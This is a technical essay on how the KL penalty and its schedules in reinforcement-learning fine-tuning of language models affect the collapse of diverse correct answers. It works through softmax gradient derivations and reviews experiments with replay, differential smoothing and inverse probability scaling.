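Suppose a prompt has a fixed list of possible answers, and the policy has a separate logit θ_i for each, so that p_i = exp(θ_i)/Σ_j exp(θ_j). Let r̄ be the policy's average reward, let ℓ_i = log(p_i/π_ref,i), and let K = Σ_i p_i·ℓ_i, which is the KL divergence from the reference. Raising θ_i changes p_i by p_i(1 − p_i) and every other p_k by −p_i·p_k. The reward part of the gradient is therefore p_i(r_i − r̄). The KL part is −β·p_i(ℓ_i − K), because the terms that come from differentiating the logarithm cancel. Adding the two gives

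∂J/∂θ_i = p_i·[(r_i − r̄) − β(ℓ_i − K)].

This is the earlier gradient for a categorical distribution, multiplied by −β and with G_β as the target. The factor p_i appears because the policy learns from an answer only as often as it samples that answer.

Now suppose that answers 1 and 2 are correct and earn 1, and that the policy gives wrong answers, which earn 0, a share u of the time. Both correct answers then beat the average reward by u. If each logit moves at a speed equal to its gradient, log(p_1/p_2) changes at the rate

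u·(p_1 − p_2) − β·[p_1(ℓ_1 − K) − p_2(ℓ_2 − K)].

The first term is positive whenever answer 1 is more common, so the reward pushes the two answers' probabilities further apart even though both answers earn the same reward. The second term is zero when training starts, because the policy still matches the reference. Once wrong answers are rare, it is close to −2β·p_1·p_2·(ℓ_1 − ℓ_2). The difference ℓ_1 − ℓ_2 measures how far the log-ratio has moved from its reference value, so this term pulls the ratio back toward that value.

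Without a KL penalty, exp(−θ_2) − exp(−θ_1) and the sum of the logits both stay constant during training, and together they determine the ratio at any level of accuracy. In the table, training starts from a reference policy that gives answer 1 with probability 0.3, answer 2 with probability 0.2 and a single wrong answer with probability 0.5.

| Accuracy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
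| 50% (start) | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 62% | 28% | 2.2 |
| 99% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
| 99.9% | 93% | 7% | 12.8 |

The target for a small positive β would keep the ratio at 1.5. Under these equations, the ratio instead grows without limit, although each tenfold reduction in errors takes about ten times as long as the previous one.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives the reward part of this equation and concludes that collapse is inevitable, with ratios that diverge exponentially. With tied rewards, the ratios diverge much more slowly, because the push weakens as errors disappear. The paper also argues that a KL penalty only opposes the collapse, but the penalty eventually overcomes it if every answer keeps some probability and the updates are exact, because the full gradient is then zero only at G_β. For example, GX-Chen and colleagues'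 simulation with 100 outputs ended at the reference ratio of 15 to 1.

How much the ratio drifts before then depends on β. In the 99% row of the table, the push is about 0.006. The pull would be 0.036 at β = 0.1 but only 0.0004 at β = 0.001. GRPO also divides each reward difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For large groups at 99% accuracy, this makes the push ten times stronger, about 0.065, which is more than the pull at either value of β.

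The reward and KL gradients on a rare answer's logit both shrink with the answer's probability. Under exact updates, an answer whose probability has fallen to one in a million takes several hundred times as long to recover as one at one in a thousand. In practice it may never recover, because training usually estimates the KL term from the same sampled responses as the reward, and an answer that appears in no sample gets no direct update from either term.

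Unequal rewards can temporarily move training away from its target. Suppose a common answer has probability 50% and reward 0.9, a rare one has probability 5% and reward 1, and the rest are wrong and have reward 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the reward gradients are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the common answer and 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 for the rare one. The common answer gains eight times as fast, although the target at β = 0.01 gives the rare one more than 99.9% of the probability.

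A real language model has no separate logit for each answer, so these equations leave out how an update to one answer affects the others.

### Correct answers that training never samples

*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) traces the loss of diversity to two biases. In the paper's simplified model, training draws N responses from the reference policy and checks them. Each correct response in the sample gets a reward of 1, and every other response gets 0, including correct ones that were not sampled. The policy then becomes the exact KL-regularised optimum for these estimated rewards.

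The effect they call selection bias comes from sampling. A response with probability p appears at least once in N samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 16 samples, this is 81% for a response that the reference gives 10% of the time, and 15% for one that it gives 1% of the time. Missing a correct response matters more when β is small, because the optimum multiplies the odds of a sampled correct response against a missed one by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 but only 2.7 at β = 1. Real training draws new samples after each update, so a missed response can still appear later, but this becomes less likely as its probability falls.

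Under their other bias, reinforcement bias, a correct response gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. This does not narrow the mix of correct answers. If two answers rise from 30% and 20% to 60% and 40%, the more common one gains more percentage points, but the ratio stays at 3 to 2. So in this model, all the narrowing among correct answers comes from the ones the sample missed. The gradient feedback in the previous section is a separate effect, since it occurs even when every reward is known.

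The proposed remedy, differential smoothing, subtracts γ·log π_ref(y) from the reward of correct responses only. The optimal policy then gives each correct response a probability proportional to π_ref(y)^(1−γ/β). If γ = β/2, a correct response that is 9 times as likely as another under the reference becomes only 3 times as likely. The practical version, DS-GRPO, uses the log-probability under a recent copy of the policy instead of the reference, and adds a term of the opposite sign for wrong responses.

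Gai and colleagues tested DS-GRPO on mathematics problems and on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver uses given numbers to write an equation that reaches a target. On Countdown, DS-GRPO raised pass@k by about 4% at every k. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. They also compared both methods with the untrained model at much larger k, and the table gives the change in percentage points.

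| Attempts (k) | GRPO | DS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

Ordinary GRPO did slightly better than DS-GRPO between 16 and 128 attempts. But at 8,192 attempts, GRPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model, and DS-GRPO solved more. This fits the idea that ordinary training suppresses rare correct answers, which only show up after thousands of samples.

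An entropy bonus on all responses had less consistent effects. It raised pass@8 by 3.4% on Countdown, where problems had an average of 15.7 solutions, but lowered it by 9.0% on logic puzzles, which had an average of 1.5. This bonus spreads probability over wrong answers as well as right ones, which does more harm than good when few answers are right.

### Collapse and replay in ModeBench

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark called ModeBench to measure the loss of correct answers directly. Its problems have several solutions, and a program checks each response and identifies which solution it is. One of the five kinds of problem asks the model to colour a graph so that connected points differ, and each valid colouring counts as a mode. Diversity is the chance that two correct responses to the same problem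 belong to different modes. It is zero if the model always gives the same solution, and one half if it divides its correct answers equally between two.

The experiments used models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained on 384 problems of each kind and tested on 128 others. In the largest model, diversity fell in 14 of 15 comparisons across three training algorithms and five kinds of problem. On the Python problems, the untrained model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

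d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute this to early leaders. A mode with a small initial advantage appears more often in the samples, gets more reinforcement and becomes commoner still, as in the equations above.

They also added a KL penalty to Dr.GRPO in the smallest model, with β between 0.001 and 0.3. Averaged over three kinds of problem, larger coefficients preserved more diversity and lowered pass@8. This is good evidence that training was missing its target. All correct answers earned the same reward, so the target has the same mix of them at every β, and a policy that reached it would have shown no such trend. (The test problems were new to the model, and the set with enough correct answers to measure can change with β, so the comparison isn't exact.)

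The KL penalty worked well where the reference model was already varied. On a meal-planning task, diversity was 0.91 before training and 0.93 after training at β = 0.3, with a pass@8 of 83%. On an algebra task, training with the same coefficient resulted in a diversity of 0.10 and a pass@8 of 21%.

Their remedy is to replay examples of modes that training has already found. The first time training finds a mode, the program stores one example of it, up to a limit of 16 examples per problem. Later updates raise the probability of the stored examples, weighting each mode equally regardless of how often the policy finds it. For a problem with k stored modes, the loss on the modes' probabilities p_m is −(1/k)·Σ log p_m. This equals the forward KL from a uniform distribution to the policy's relative probabilities for the stored modes, minus the log of their total probability, plus a constant.

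In the softmax model, replay moves the logit of a stored answer at the rate 1/k − p_i. As the answer becomes rare, this rate approaches 1/k, while the ordinary gradient approaches zero. Replay can therefore bring back an answer that the policy has stopped giving, if training found it at least once.

Adding replay to Dr.GRPO raised both accuracy and diversity.

| Model | Change in pass@8 (points) | Change in diversity |
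|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +34 | +0.29 |
| Falcon3-1B | +44 | +0.27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +28 | +0.13 |

Part of this gain came from replay supplying a training signal where there was almost none, not from protecting rare modes. Dr.GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and just 1.5% of the smallest model's groups on the Python problems were mixed in this way. But replay also helped in all six comparisons where the ordinary run had reasonably many mixed groups, raising pass@8 by 25 points and diversity by 0.14 on average.

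A cleaner test changed only the weights on the stored modes. With equal weights, the model produced 0.32 more distinct solutions per problem in eight attempts than with weights proportional to how often each mode appeared in new samples. Accuracy did not detectably differ. So some of the benefit comes from not reinforcing common modes more than rare ones.

Replay was less reliable in a 7-billion-parameter model. D'Aliberti and colleagues trained it with another algorithm, MaxRL, and ran one pair of runs on each of four tasks. Diversity rose on two of the three tasks where they could measure it and fell slightly on the third. All these tasks call for short answers that a program can sort into modes, which is much harder to do for essays or long proofs.

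### Dividing rewards by frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes to remove the factor p_i itself. Its method, inverse probability scaling, divides the reward for each outcome by that outcome's current probability. An outcome that appears half as often then counts twice as much when it does appear. With R for the sum of the rewards of all outcomes, the update to logit i becomes

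r_i − p_i·R.

For two outcomes with equal rewards, log(p_1/p_2) now changes at the rate −R·(p_1 − p_2), which makes their probabilities equal again. Training settles at p_i = r_i/R, which is a different target from G_β. If the reference favours one of two equally rewarded outcomes 15 to 1, they end at 1 to 1. With graded rewards, an outcome with half the best outcome's reward still gets half its probability.

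This feedback appears in a small test where a policy moves through a grid to one of two end points with the same reward. There are 35 paths to one and 7 to the other. With GRPO, the policy reached both early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its samples went to the end point with more paths, even with an entropy bonus. With inverse probability scaling, the policy kept reaching both about equally often, although it used only a few of the paths to each.

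The paper also reports training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers. All the runs had a KL penalty. The table gives the share of valid answers found in each trained model's samples.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16% | 44% |
| 3D structures | 32% | 90% |
| Boolean expressions | 10% | 61% |

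The method estimates an outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples and sets a minimum for that estimate. The results depend heavily on the group size and the minimum. On causal graphs, the 44% came from groups of 16 and was the best result from 15 combinations of these settings. Doubling the group size with the same minimum gave 26%. Like ordinary GRPO, the method gets no training signal about an outcome that appears in none of its samples, so it must be applied before the outcome disappears.

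### When the model can't represent the target

The feedback can remove answers even when the policy could represent the target exactly. Another possible cause is that the policy can represent only a limited family of distributions, which may not include the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) studies this second cause in a model small enough to calculate everything.

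The outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The nine sequences whose first and last tokens match are valid and have reward 1. The ideal distribution is the base model with its invalid sequences removed, which is the limit of G_β as β goes to zero. The policy being trained is a bigram model, so each token depends only on the one before it. It can't represent the ideal distribution because it chooses the last token without access to the first.

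Dymetman trained this policy by exact gradient ascent from eight random base models, whose outputs were valid 25–42% of the time. The table compares the average result at β = 0.02 with the bigram model that best fits the ideal under forward KL.

| | Trained at β = 0.02 | Best forward-KL fit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid outputs | 99.6% | 43% |
| Forward KL from the ideal | 5.86 | 0.95 |

The policy trained at β = 0.02 had an entropy of 0.23 nats, equivalent to about 1.3 equally likely sequences. The forward-KL fit came much closer to the ideal coverage, but more than half its outputs were invalid. The terms "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" describe this trade-off.

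The limited family explains only part of the collapse. For a bigram policy to always produce valid sequences, each middle token must always come with the same first and last token. There are three possible middle tokens, so a perfectly accurate policy can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences. But for the base model that Dymetman describes in detail, training at β = 0.1 put 97% of the probability on the single sequence 000. A policy that spread its probability over three valid sequences in the base model's proportions would be just as accurate and closer to the base model, so it would score higher at every positive β. The loss of the other two sequences was therefore a failure of training.

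At β = 0.2, training from the same base model did find such a spread, with 63% on 000, 20% on 111 and 14% on 222. Dymetman also trained a model without the restriction, which could represent the ideal exactly. At small β it still collapsed, because the steep reward gradient early in training pushed it towards a single sequence. Starting instead from the solution for a moderate β, which amounts to annealing in two steps, substantially reduced the collapse, though Dymetman gives no figures for this.

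A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it would have no trouble matching the first and last. The problem that could carry over to large models is prediction. To reproduce the ideal, a model must choose each next token with probability

π_ref(token | text so far) · V(text with the token) / V(text so far),

where V is the chance that the reference policy would finish the answer correctly from that point. The model therefore has to know, midway through a proof, how likely each continuation is to work. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checks no standard autoregressive model can do this exactly. They don't establish how large the error is in practice, and Dymetman calls the step from a limited family to collapse a qualitative prediction.

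The remedies in the previous sections suggest that limited capacity was not the main constraint in those experiments. With replay, the same networks produced more kinds of correct answer and were more accurate, so ordinary training had not reached the best they could represent. The evidence is weaker for long chains of reasoning, where it is harder to predict midway whether an attempt will succeed. That difficulty nearly eliminated method B in the earlier example with methods A and B.

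### Which losses a schedule could prevent

If no policy in the model's family matches the target exactly, the one with the lowest reverse KL can leave out some correct answers because keeping them would mean more mistakes. The term "mode-seeking" fits this case, since a forward-KL fit would keep those answers and accept the mistakes. An annealing schedule that ends at the same β as a constant-β run has the same best fit, so it can't prevent these omissions.

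The feedback between common answers and reinforcement is mode-seeking in a looser sense, because it comes from averaging over the policy's own samples, which reverse KL also averages over. But this feedback is just as strong when β is zero and the objective has no KL term. The KL penalty opposes it, so the penalty does not cause this part of the loss of diversity.

An annealing schedule could reduce this part. The push is strongest while wrong answers are common, so a large β is most useful early. Suppose the policy in the first table trains at β = 0.2 until it reaches that target, then continues with no penalty. When its accuracy reaches 99.9%, the ratio between the two correct answers is 2.1, compared with 12.8 for a run that never had a penalty. But a constant β of 0.2 would already give 99.3% accuracy with a ratio of 1.5, so annealing can add little accuracy on this problem. It can add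 more on hard problems. If the reference is right only 1% of the time, the target at β = 0.2 is right 60% of the time, and higher accuracy requires a smaller β.

A large β early on also gives training more time to sample rare correct answers before suppressing them, but it doesn't make them more common relative to other correct answers than they were in the reference model. If an answer has become too rare to sample, lowering β only weakens the KL penalty that could bring it back.

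## Does a KL schedule change where training ends?

A schedule can't change the end point of ideal training, in which the policy can represent any distribution and training runs until it converges. For every positive β, J then has a single maximum, G_β, and no lower peaks where training could get stuck. This is because J is strictly concave, which means an equal mixture of two different policies always scores higher than the average of their scores.

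A fully converged run therefore ends at the target for its last β, whatever coefficients came before. In the earlier example with four answers, training ends with 97% of the probability on answer 3 whether β is lowered from 1 to 0.02 or held at 0.02 from the start.

Real training can depart from this ideal by stopping early, using a model that can't represent the target, failing to sample rare answers, or ending with β at exactly zero.

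### The path of ideal training

In one idealised form of training, a schedule doesn't even change the route. A natural gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's distribution, not its parameters. This removes the factor p_i that slows ordinary gradients on rare answers. If training follows the exact natural gradient, each log-probability changes at the rate

d/dt log π(y) = r(y) − β(t)·log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − c(t),

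where c(t) is the same for every response and keeps the probabilities summing to one. A policy that starts at the reference then always has the form

π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(s(t)·r(y)), with ds/dt = 1 − β(t)·s and s(0) = 0.

This is the target distribution for a coefficient of 1/s. All schedules move the policy along the same curve of targets and differ only in speed.

Without a penalty, s equals t, so the policy at time t is exactly the optimum for β = 1/t. In *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, Müller and Cayci (2024) prove this for tasks with many steps. Training at a constant β is already a kind of annealing, because s equals (1 − e^(−βt))/β and the policy passes through the optimum for every larger β on its way to G_β.

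*Properties and limitations of geometric tempering for gradient flow dynamics* (Crucinio and Pathiraja, 2026) studies the same process as a way of sampling from a known distribution. It proves that replacing the final target with a series of intermediate ones never speeds up convergence. The equation for s gives a similar result for RLHF. After 10 units of time with β held at 0.1, the policy reaches the target for β = 0.16. If β is instead 1 for the first five units and 0.1 for the next five, the policy reaches only the target for β = 0.22.

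The average reward rises with s whenever the rewards differ. Two runs with the same average reward therefore have the same s, and so the same policy. Under exact natural gradients, annealing can't produce more diversity than a constant β at equal reward.

Training with ordinary gradients moves the policy off this curve because it favours answers that are already common, as in the earlier example with two correct answers. A schedule can help only through such departures.

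### Stopping early

A run that stops before it converges ends closer to the reference policy than the optimal policy for its final β is. Under natural gradients, a run with β = 0.001 that lasts 10 units of time ends at the policy that is optimal for β = 0.1005. A run of the same length with no penalty ends at the optimal policy for β = 0.1, which is nearly the same. This is another reason to expect little difference between coefficients of 0 and 0.001.

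Early stopping can also make annealing look better than it is, because an annealed run is usually closer to the reference than a constant-β run after the same number of updates. Stopping the constant-β run sooner could give the same result.

### Limited models and missing samples

If the model can't represent every distribution, the argument from mixtures fails, because the model may be unable to represent a mixture of two policies that it can represent individually. J can then have several local maxima at the same β, and a schedule can affect which one training reaches. In Dymetman's three-token example, training at β = 0.1 ended on a single sequence, although the restricted model could have kept three. At β = 0.5, the same model spread its probability over about 19 sequences, many of them invalid. Lowering β slowly from there might keep the three valid sequences that the model can combine,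 but it couldn't recover the other six.

The final coefficient also determines how much diversity a limited model should give up for accuracy. For a reward of 1 or 0, Dymetman writes the difference in J between two policies as

(difference in accuracy) − β·(difference in KL from the reference).

Suppose a policy can become slightly more accurate by dropping half of its correct answers, which adds log 2, or about 0.69, to its KL from the reference. At β = 0.1, dropping them improves J only if accuracy rises by more than 6.9 percentage points. At β = 0.001, a rise of 0.07 points is enough. So if a schedule ends at β = 0.001, dropping those answers improves the final objective for almost any gain in accuracy, no matter how gradually the schedule lowered β.

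If an answer becomes so rare that training never samples it again, the run effectively optimises over the remaining answers and ends near G_β with the lost answer removed and the other probabilities rescaled. The schedule can influence which answers are lost, and changing β later may not bring them back.

Losing an answer can even increase diversity. If training at β = 0.02 loses answer 3 in the four-answer example, it ends with 62.5% of the probability on answer 1 and 37.5% on answer 2. Because the run has missed the best answer, its entropy is 0.66 nats instead of 0.17, and its average reward is 1.0 instead of 1.10.

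### Ending with no penalty

When β is exactly zero and several answers tie for the highest reward, many policies are optimal, and the path of training determines which one the model reaches. The table compares three update rules without a KL penalty. Each starts with 30% probability on answer 1, 20% on answer 2 and 50% on a wrong answer. Answers 1 and 2 are both correct and earn a reward of 1.

| Update rule | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
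|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, at convergence | 60% | 40% |
| Projected update, at convergence | 55% | 45% |
| Ordinary softmax gradient, at 99.9% accuracy | 93% | 7% |

The projected update adds a multiple of each answer's reward to its probability and then moves to the nearest valid distribution. *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods* (Li and Wei, 2026) proves that a broad class of rules, including the natural gradient and the projected update, converges to some optimal policy even when there are many, but it doesn't identify which one. The natural gradient ends at the filtered reference, which is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, even without a penalty, while the ordinary gradient drifts away from it.

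A slowly vanishing penalty can also determine which optimal policy training reaches. Li and Wei describe an earlier method, homotopic policy mirror descent, that adds an entropy term and gradually reduces its weight. Its policies converge to the optimal policy with the highest entropy, which here would be a 50–50 split. With a KL penalty, the targets approach the filtered reference, which has a 60–40 split. If training stays close to each target as β falls, it also ends at the filtered reference. This is the best theoretical case for annealing, because the schedule leads to a varied policy even though the final objective doesn't distinguish it from a collapsed one.

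β has to fall more slowly as it gets smaller, because the pull towards the target weakens with it. For ordinary softmax gradients and a 60–40 split, correcting most of an error in the ratio takes about 2/β units of time, which is 10 units at β = 0.2, 100 at 0.02 and 1,000 at 0.002. A schedule that halves β at regular intervals will therefore eventually lower it too fast for the policy to keep up. *Entropy annealing for policy mirror descent in continuous time and space* (Sethi, Šiška and Zhang, 2024) proves that a continuous-time version of this kind of training converges to a solution of the unpenalised problem if the entropy penalty decays at suitable polynomial rates.

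Drift resumes once the penalty is removed, but it can be very slow. The push that separates the two correct answers is proportional to the share of wrong answers, which in this example is 0.7% at the target for β = 0.2 and 0.005% at the target for β = 0.1. A run that follows the targets down to 0.1 before removing the penalty therefore drifts about 150 times more slowly than one that removes it at 0.2. Random variation between samples can still cause drift, so holding β at a small positive value is safer than setting it to zero.

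All of this depends on several responses tying for the highest reward. With a learned reward model, the optimal policy usually narrows to one response as the KL coefficient falls, so lowering the coefficient slowly would help the trained policy track that optimum and lose its diversity.

### Comparison with annealed variational inference

The targets in RLHF follow the same kind of path as those in annealed variational inference. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove that the targets for different coefficients are all geometric mixtures of the reference and any one of the other targets:

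G_{β/λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ)·G_β(y)^λ.

If β_f is the final coefficient and b = β_f/β, the targets follow the path π_ref^(1−b)·G_{β_f}^b, which variational inference also uses when it anneals from a chosen starting distribution. The value of b is 0 when β is infinite and 1 when β reaches β_f. RLHF also meets the condition that the target's density is known up to a constant, because training can compute π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) for any sampled response.

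Fogliani and colleagues, however, started their fitted means in random directions, whereas an RLHF policy starts exactly at the reference, which is its target at the highest temperature. A hot phase, when β is very large, leaves the policy almost nothing to learn, so it can't repair a poor start or make rare answers more common.

The two kinds of model also move probability differently. A Gaussian component has to travel across the space between modes, which is easier when the target is flat. A language model can raise the probability of one answer and lower that of another without passing through intermediate answers. Crucinio and Pathiraja call this creating and removing mass in place, and they prove that intermediate targets never speed up its convergence. Annealing in RLHF would therefore have to help by keeping answers available for sampling, rather than by making it easier to move between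 them.

Variational inference also has a correct place to stop, at b = 1. In RLHF, β_f is a choice, and nothing in the mathematics singles it out. Liu and colleagues apply the mixture formula to each token as the model writes, which imitates a smaller coefficient without retraining. In one example, a chat model's refusal of a harmful request was clear at λ = 1 but began to lose coherence at λ = 10, the equivalent of dividing β by ten. (The token-by-token formula is only an approximation, so it may be partly responsible.)

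Cooling usually moves the policy away from the diverse distribution. In the four-answer example, the target at β = 0.02 has lost most of the reference's entropy. The reward that shapes this target may also be wrong. Fitting the final distribution more closely is an improvement in variational inference, but in RLHF it can mean fitting the reward model's mistakes more closely.

Choosing the speed is harder as well. The critical stage for Fogliani and colleagues came when b was around 1/R², a single value for the whole problem. In RLHF, each prompt has its own. With a reward of 1 or 0, Dymetman's formula for the target with accuracy μ is

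β = 1 / (log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − a)/a]),

where a is the reference's accuracy on that prompt. The target is right half the time at β = 0.46 if the reference is right 10% of the time, at 0.22 if it is right 1% of the time, and at 0.07 if it succeeds once in a million attempts. A schedule that cools slowly between 0.3 and 0.1 but quickly below that may suit the second prompt and rush the third.

### Resetting the reference is a hidden form of annealing

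Some training runs keep β fixed but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If every round between resets converges, this has the same effect as lowering β. The first round ends at

π_1(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

This policy becomes the reference for the next round, which ends at

π_2(y) ∝ π_1(y)·exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(2r(y)/β).

After k rounds the exponent is k·r(y)/β, so the policy is the target for β/k with the original reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation. In the four-answer example, 50 converged rounds at β = 1 end with 97% of the probability on answer 3, the same as one run at β = 0.02. A reader couldn't tell this from a log that records a constant β of 1.

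If β differs between rounds, the values of 1/β add up. Two rounds at β = 0.2 and β = 0.1 give 5 + 10 = 15, the same as one run at β ≈ 0.067. Resets can therefore never move the policy back towards the original reference, even if β rises from one round to the next.

*A connection between Tempering and Entropic Mirror Descent* (2023) shows that repeated optimisation steps, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous distribution, produce a sequence of annealed distributions. It also justifies a common rule for choosing the steps, which is to keep the divergence between neighbouring distributions small and constant. In RLHF, the KL between two nearby targets is roughly half the reward's variance times the squared change in 1/β. With a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is highest when the policy is right half the time. At 99% accuracy, 1/β could rise about five times as fast as at 50%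 for the same divergence.

Resets and schedules stop being equivalent when the rounds don't converge. With a fixed reference, the penalty still pulls towards the original proportions, though more weakly as β falls. After a reset, it pulls towards whatever proportions the last round left. If each round makes a common answer 10% more likely relative to a rare one than the target does, the ratio is off by a factor of 2.6 after ten rounds, and the penalty doesn't correct it. However, resets keep the penalty at full strength, so each round can converge faster than training at β/k would.

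### Raising β late in training

The opposite schedule trains with a small β first and raises it later. In ideal training, this also ends at the target for the last β, which is closer to the reference than the target for the first. In the four-answer example, raising β from 0.02 back to 0.1 would increase the entropy from 0.17 to 1.08 nats and lower the average reward from 1.10 to 1.03. Training with a constant β of 0.1 would end at the same target.

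When correct answers earn equal rewards, their relative proportions are the same at the small-β and large-β targets, so raising β late in training can only undo drift from those proportions. It should do this faster than keeping β small would, because the pull is proportional to β. But it can restore only answers that still appear in training.

Suppose the reference gives an answer 10% of the time and the policy now gives it 0.01% of the time. It will appear in only 0.16% of groups of 16 samples. When it does appear, the penalty adds β·log(0.1/0.0001), or 6.9β, to its reward. This is 0.69 at β = 0.1, a strong push, but only 0.007 at β = 0.001. When it doesn't appear and all 16 samples are the same common answer, they all receive the same penalty. Subtracting the group average, as GRPO does with rewards, then leaves no update at all. (Real responses differ in wording, so some update usually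 remains, but it concerns the wording of the common answer.)

#### Computing the KL over the full vocabulary

Training can instead compute the KL over every next token at each position, including the tokens it didn't sample. If the choice between the two answers in the last example depended on a single token, with the same probabilities, the full calculation would raise the rare token's logit by about 0.0007β every time the policy reached that position. The sampled estimate would give the same average increase, but nearly all of it would come from the one visit in 10,000 when the policy picks the rare token.

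The push is small because reverse KL weights each token by its probability under the policy. Forward KL over the full vocabulary would give a push of β times the difference between the reference's probability and the policy's, or about 0.1β. That is about 140 times larger, but using forward KL also changes the target.

Either calculation covers only the positions that the policy reaches. If the rare token begins a different proof, the later steps of that proof get no correction until the policy chooses the token. Raising the token's probability can bring the proof back if the model can still produce those steps. If training on other answers has damaged that ability, the policy may start the proof but fail to finish it.

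## What have experiments with a changing KL coefficient found?

Researchers have varied the KL coefficient during training since the first RLHF experiments on language models. Most wanted to control how far the policy moves from its reference model, or to let it move further late in training. Hardly any measured whether the policy's answers became more or less diverse.

### Holding the policy at a set distance

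Ziegler and colleagues introduced their feedback controller so that runs would end at similar distances from the reference and be easier to compare. At each update, it measures the relative error,

e_t = (KL(π_t‖π_ref) − KL_target) / KL_target,

and cuts it off at −0.2 and 0.2. In the form that Lambert gives, the next coefficient is then

β_{t+1} = β_t·(1 + 0.1·e_t).

Because of the cut-off, β needs at least 35 updates to double.

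A controlled run starts out like annealing. The policy begins at the reference, where the KL is zero, so β falls by 2% per update until the KL reaches 80% of the chosen distance. But β rises again if the KL exceeds the chosen distance. In ideal training, each distance corresponds to one constant β, so a controlled run that settles ends at the same target distribution as a run with that β throughout.

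The controller targets a KL distance from the reference and doesn't measure diversity. Suppose the reference gives one stock answer 10% of the time, each of ten unusual answers 1% of the time, and bad answers the rest of the time. A policy that always gives the stock answer has a KL of log 10, or 2.3, from the reference. A policy that divides its answers equally among the ten unusual ones has the same KL, so the controller would treat the two policies alike.

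An adaptive controller can also react late. If the policy takes 200 updates to approach the chosen distance, β falls below 2% of its starting value and needs about as many updates to recover. A lag like this might explain a result in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023). PPO with an adaptive controller, starting from β = 0.05, gained reward at first but began to lose it midway. By then the policy had moved so far from the original model that the penalty outweighed the reward. PPO without KL control converged to a high reward but ended much further from the original model. The experiment tracked only reward and KL.

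Lambert traces the idea of adjusting β during training to the original PPO paper, which had a variant that doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target. Practitioners have since returned to a small constant β or no KL penalty, and TRL, a widely used training library, has deleted its code for adjusting β.

### A falling penalty compared with no penalty

Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*, lowered β with the stated aim of preserving entropy. They trained models to turn plain-English questions into SQL database queries. The model can run a draft query on the real database, look at columns and search stored values before it answers. GRPO samples 16 attempts at each question, and most of the reward depends on whether the final query returns the right rows.

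They tested the schedule on Gemma 4 E4B, the smaller of their two models. One run had no KL penalty, and the other had β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero from step 80. The table compares the runs on 1,534 questions about databases that were not in the training data. Greedy accuracy comes from always choosing the most likely next token, and the vote uses the most common query result among 16 samples. The accuracies for the run without a penalty are calculated from the reported gaps of 2.09 and 1.96 points.

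| | No penalty | Falling β |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, start to end | 0.40 to 0.10 | 0.40 to 0.20 |
| Greedy accuracy | about 66.4% | 68.45% |
| Accuracy with a vote | about 68.8% | 70.73% |

Greedy accuracy was 65.12% before training, so the scheduled run gained more than twice as much as the run without a penalty. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed within 40 steps and accuracy stalled, while the scheduled run was still improving after step 100.

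This is a real benefit, but the experiment doesn't show that annealing caused it, because no run used a constant penalty. The run without a penalty lost three quarters of its entropy in the first 40 steps, when the scheduled run's β was constant at 0.005. Keeping β at that value to the end might have preserved as much entropy, or more.

Token entropy is also a poor measure of diversity here because a model can write the same SQL query in many ways, such as by renaming a table or reordering conditions, without changing its approach. Kakkar and colleagues counted distinct queries only to compare model sizes. Sets of 16 samples contained an average of 6.31 different query texts from E4B and 3.37 from the larger, 31-billion-parameter model. The same count for the two E4B runs would have been more informative than their entropies, though it would still treat two wordings of one query as different.

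Voting can help more when samples differ, but it added about 2.3 points in the scheduled run and 2.4 in the run without a penalty, so the extra entropy did not make voting more helpful. This is weak evidence about diversity, because voting can also fail when the correct answers are varied but outnumbered.

Kakkar and colleagues measured coverage only for the larger model, using pass@16. Training with the schedule raised that model's greedy accuracy from 71.2% to 73.7% and left pass@16 almost unchanged, at 76.9% before and 77.2% after. But they give no pass@16 figure for a run without the schedule, and ordinary GRPO may not have reduced coverage either. In Gai and colleagues' mathematics tests, GRPO fell behind the untrained model only after thousands of attempts.

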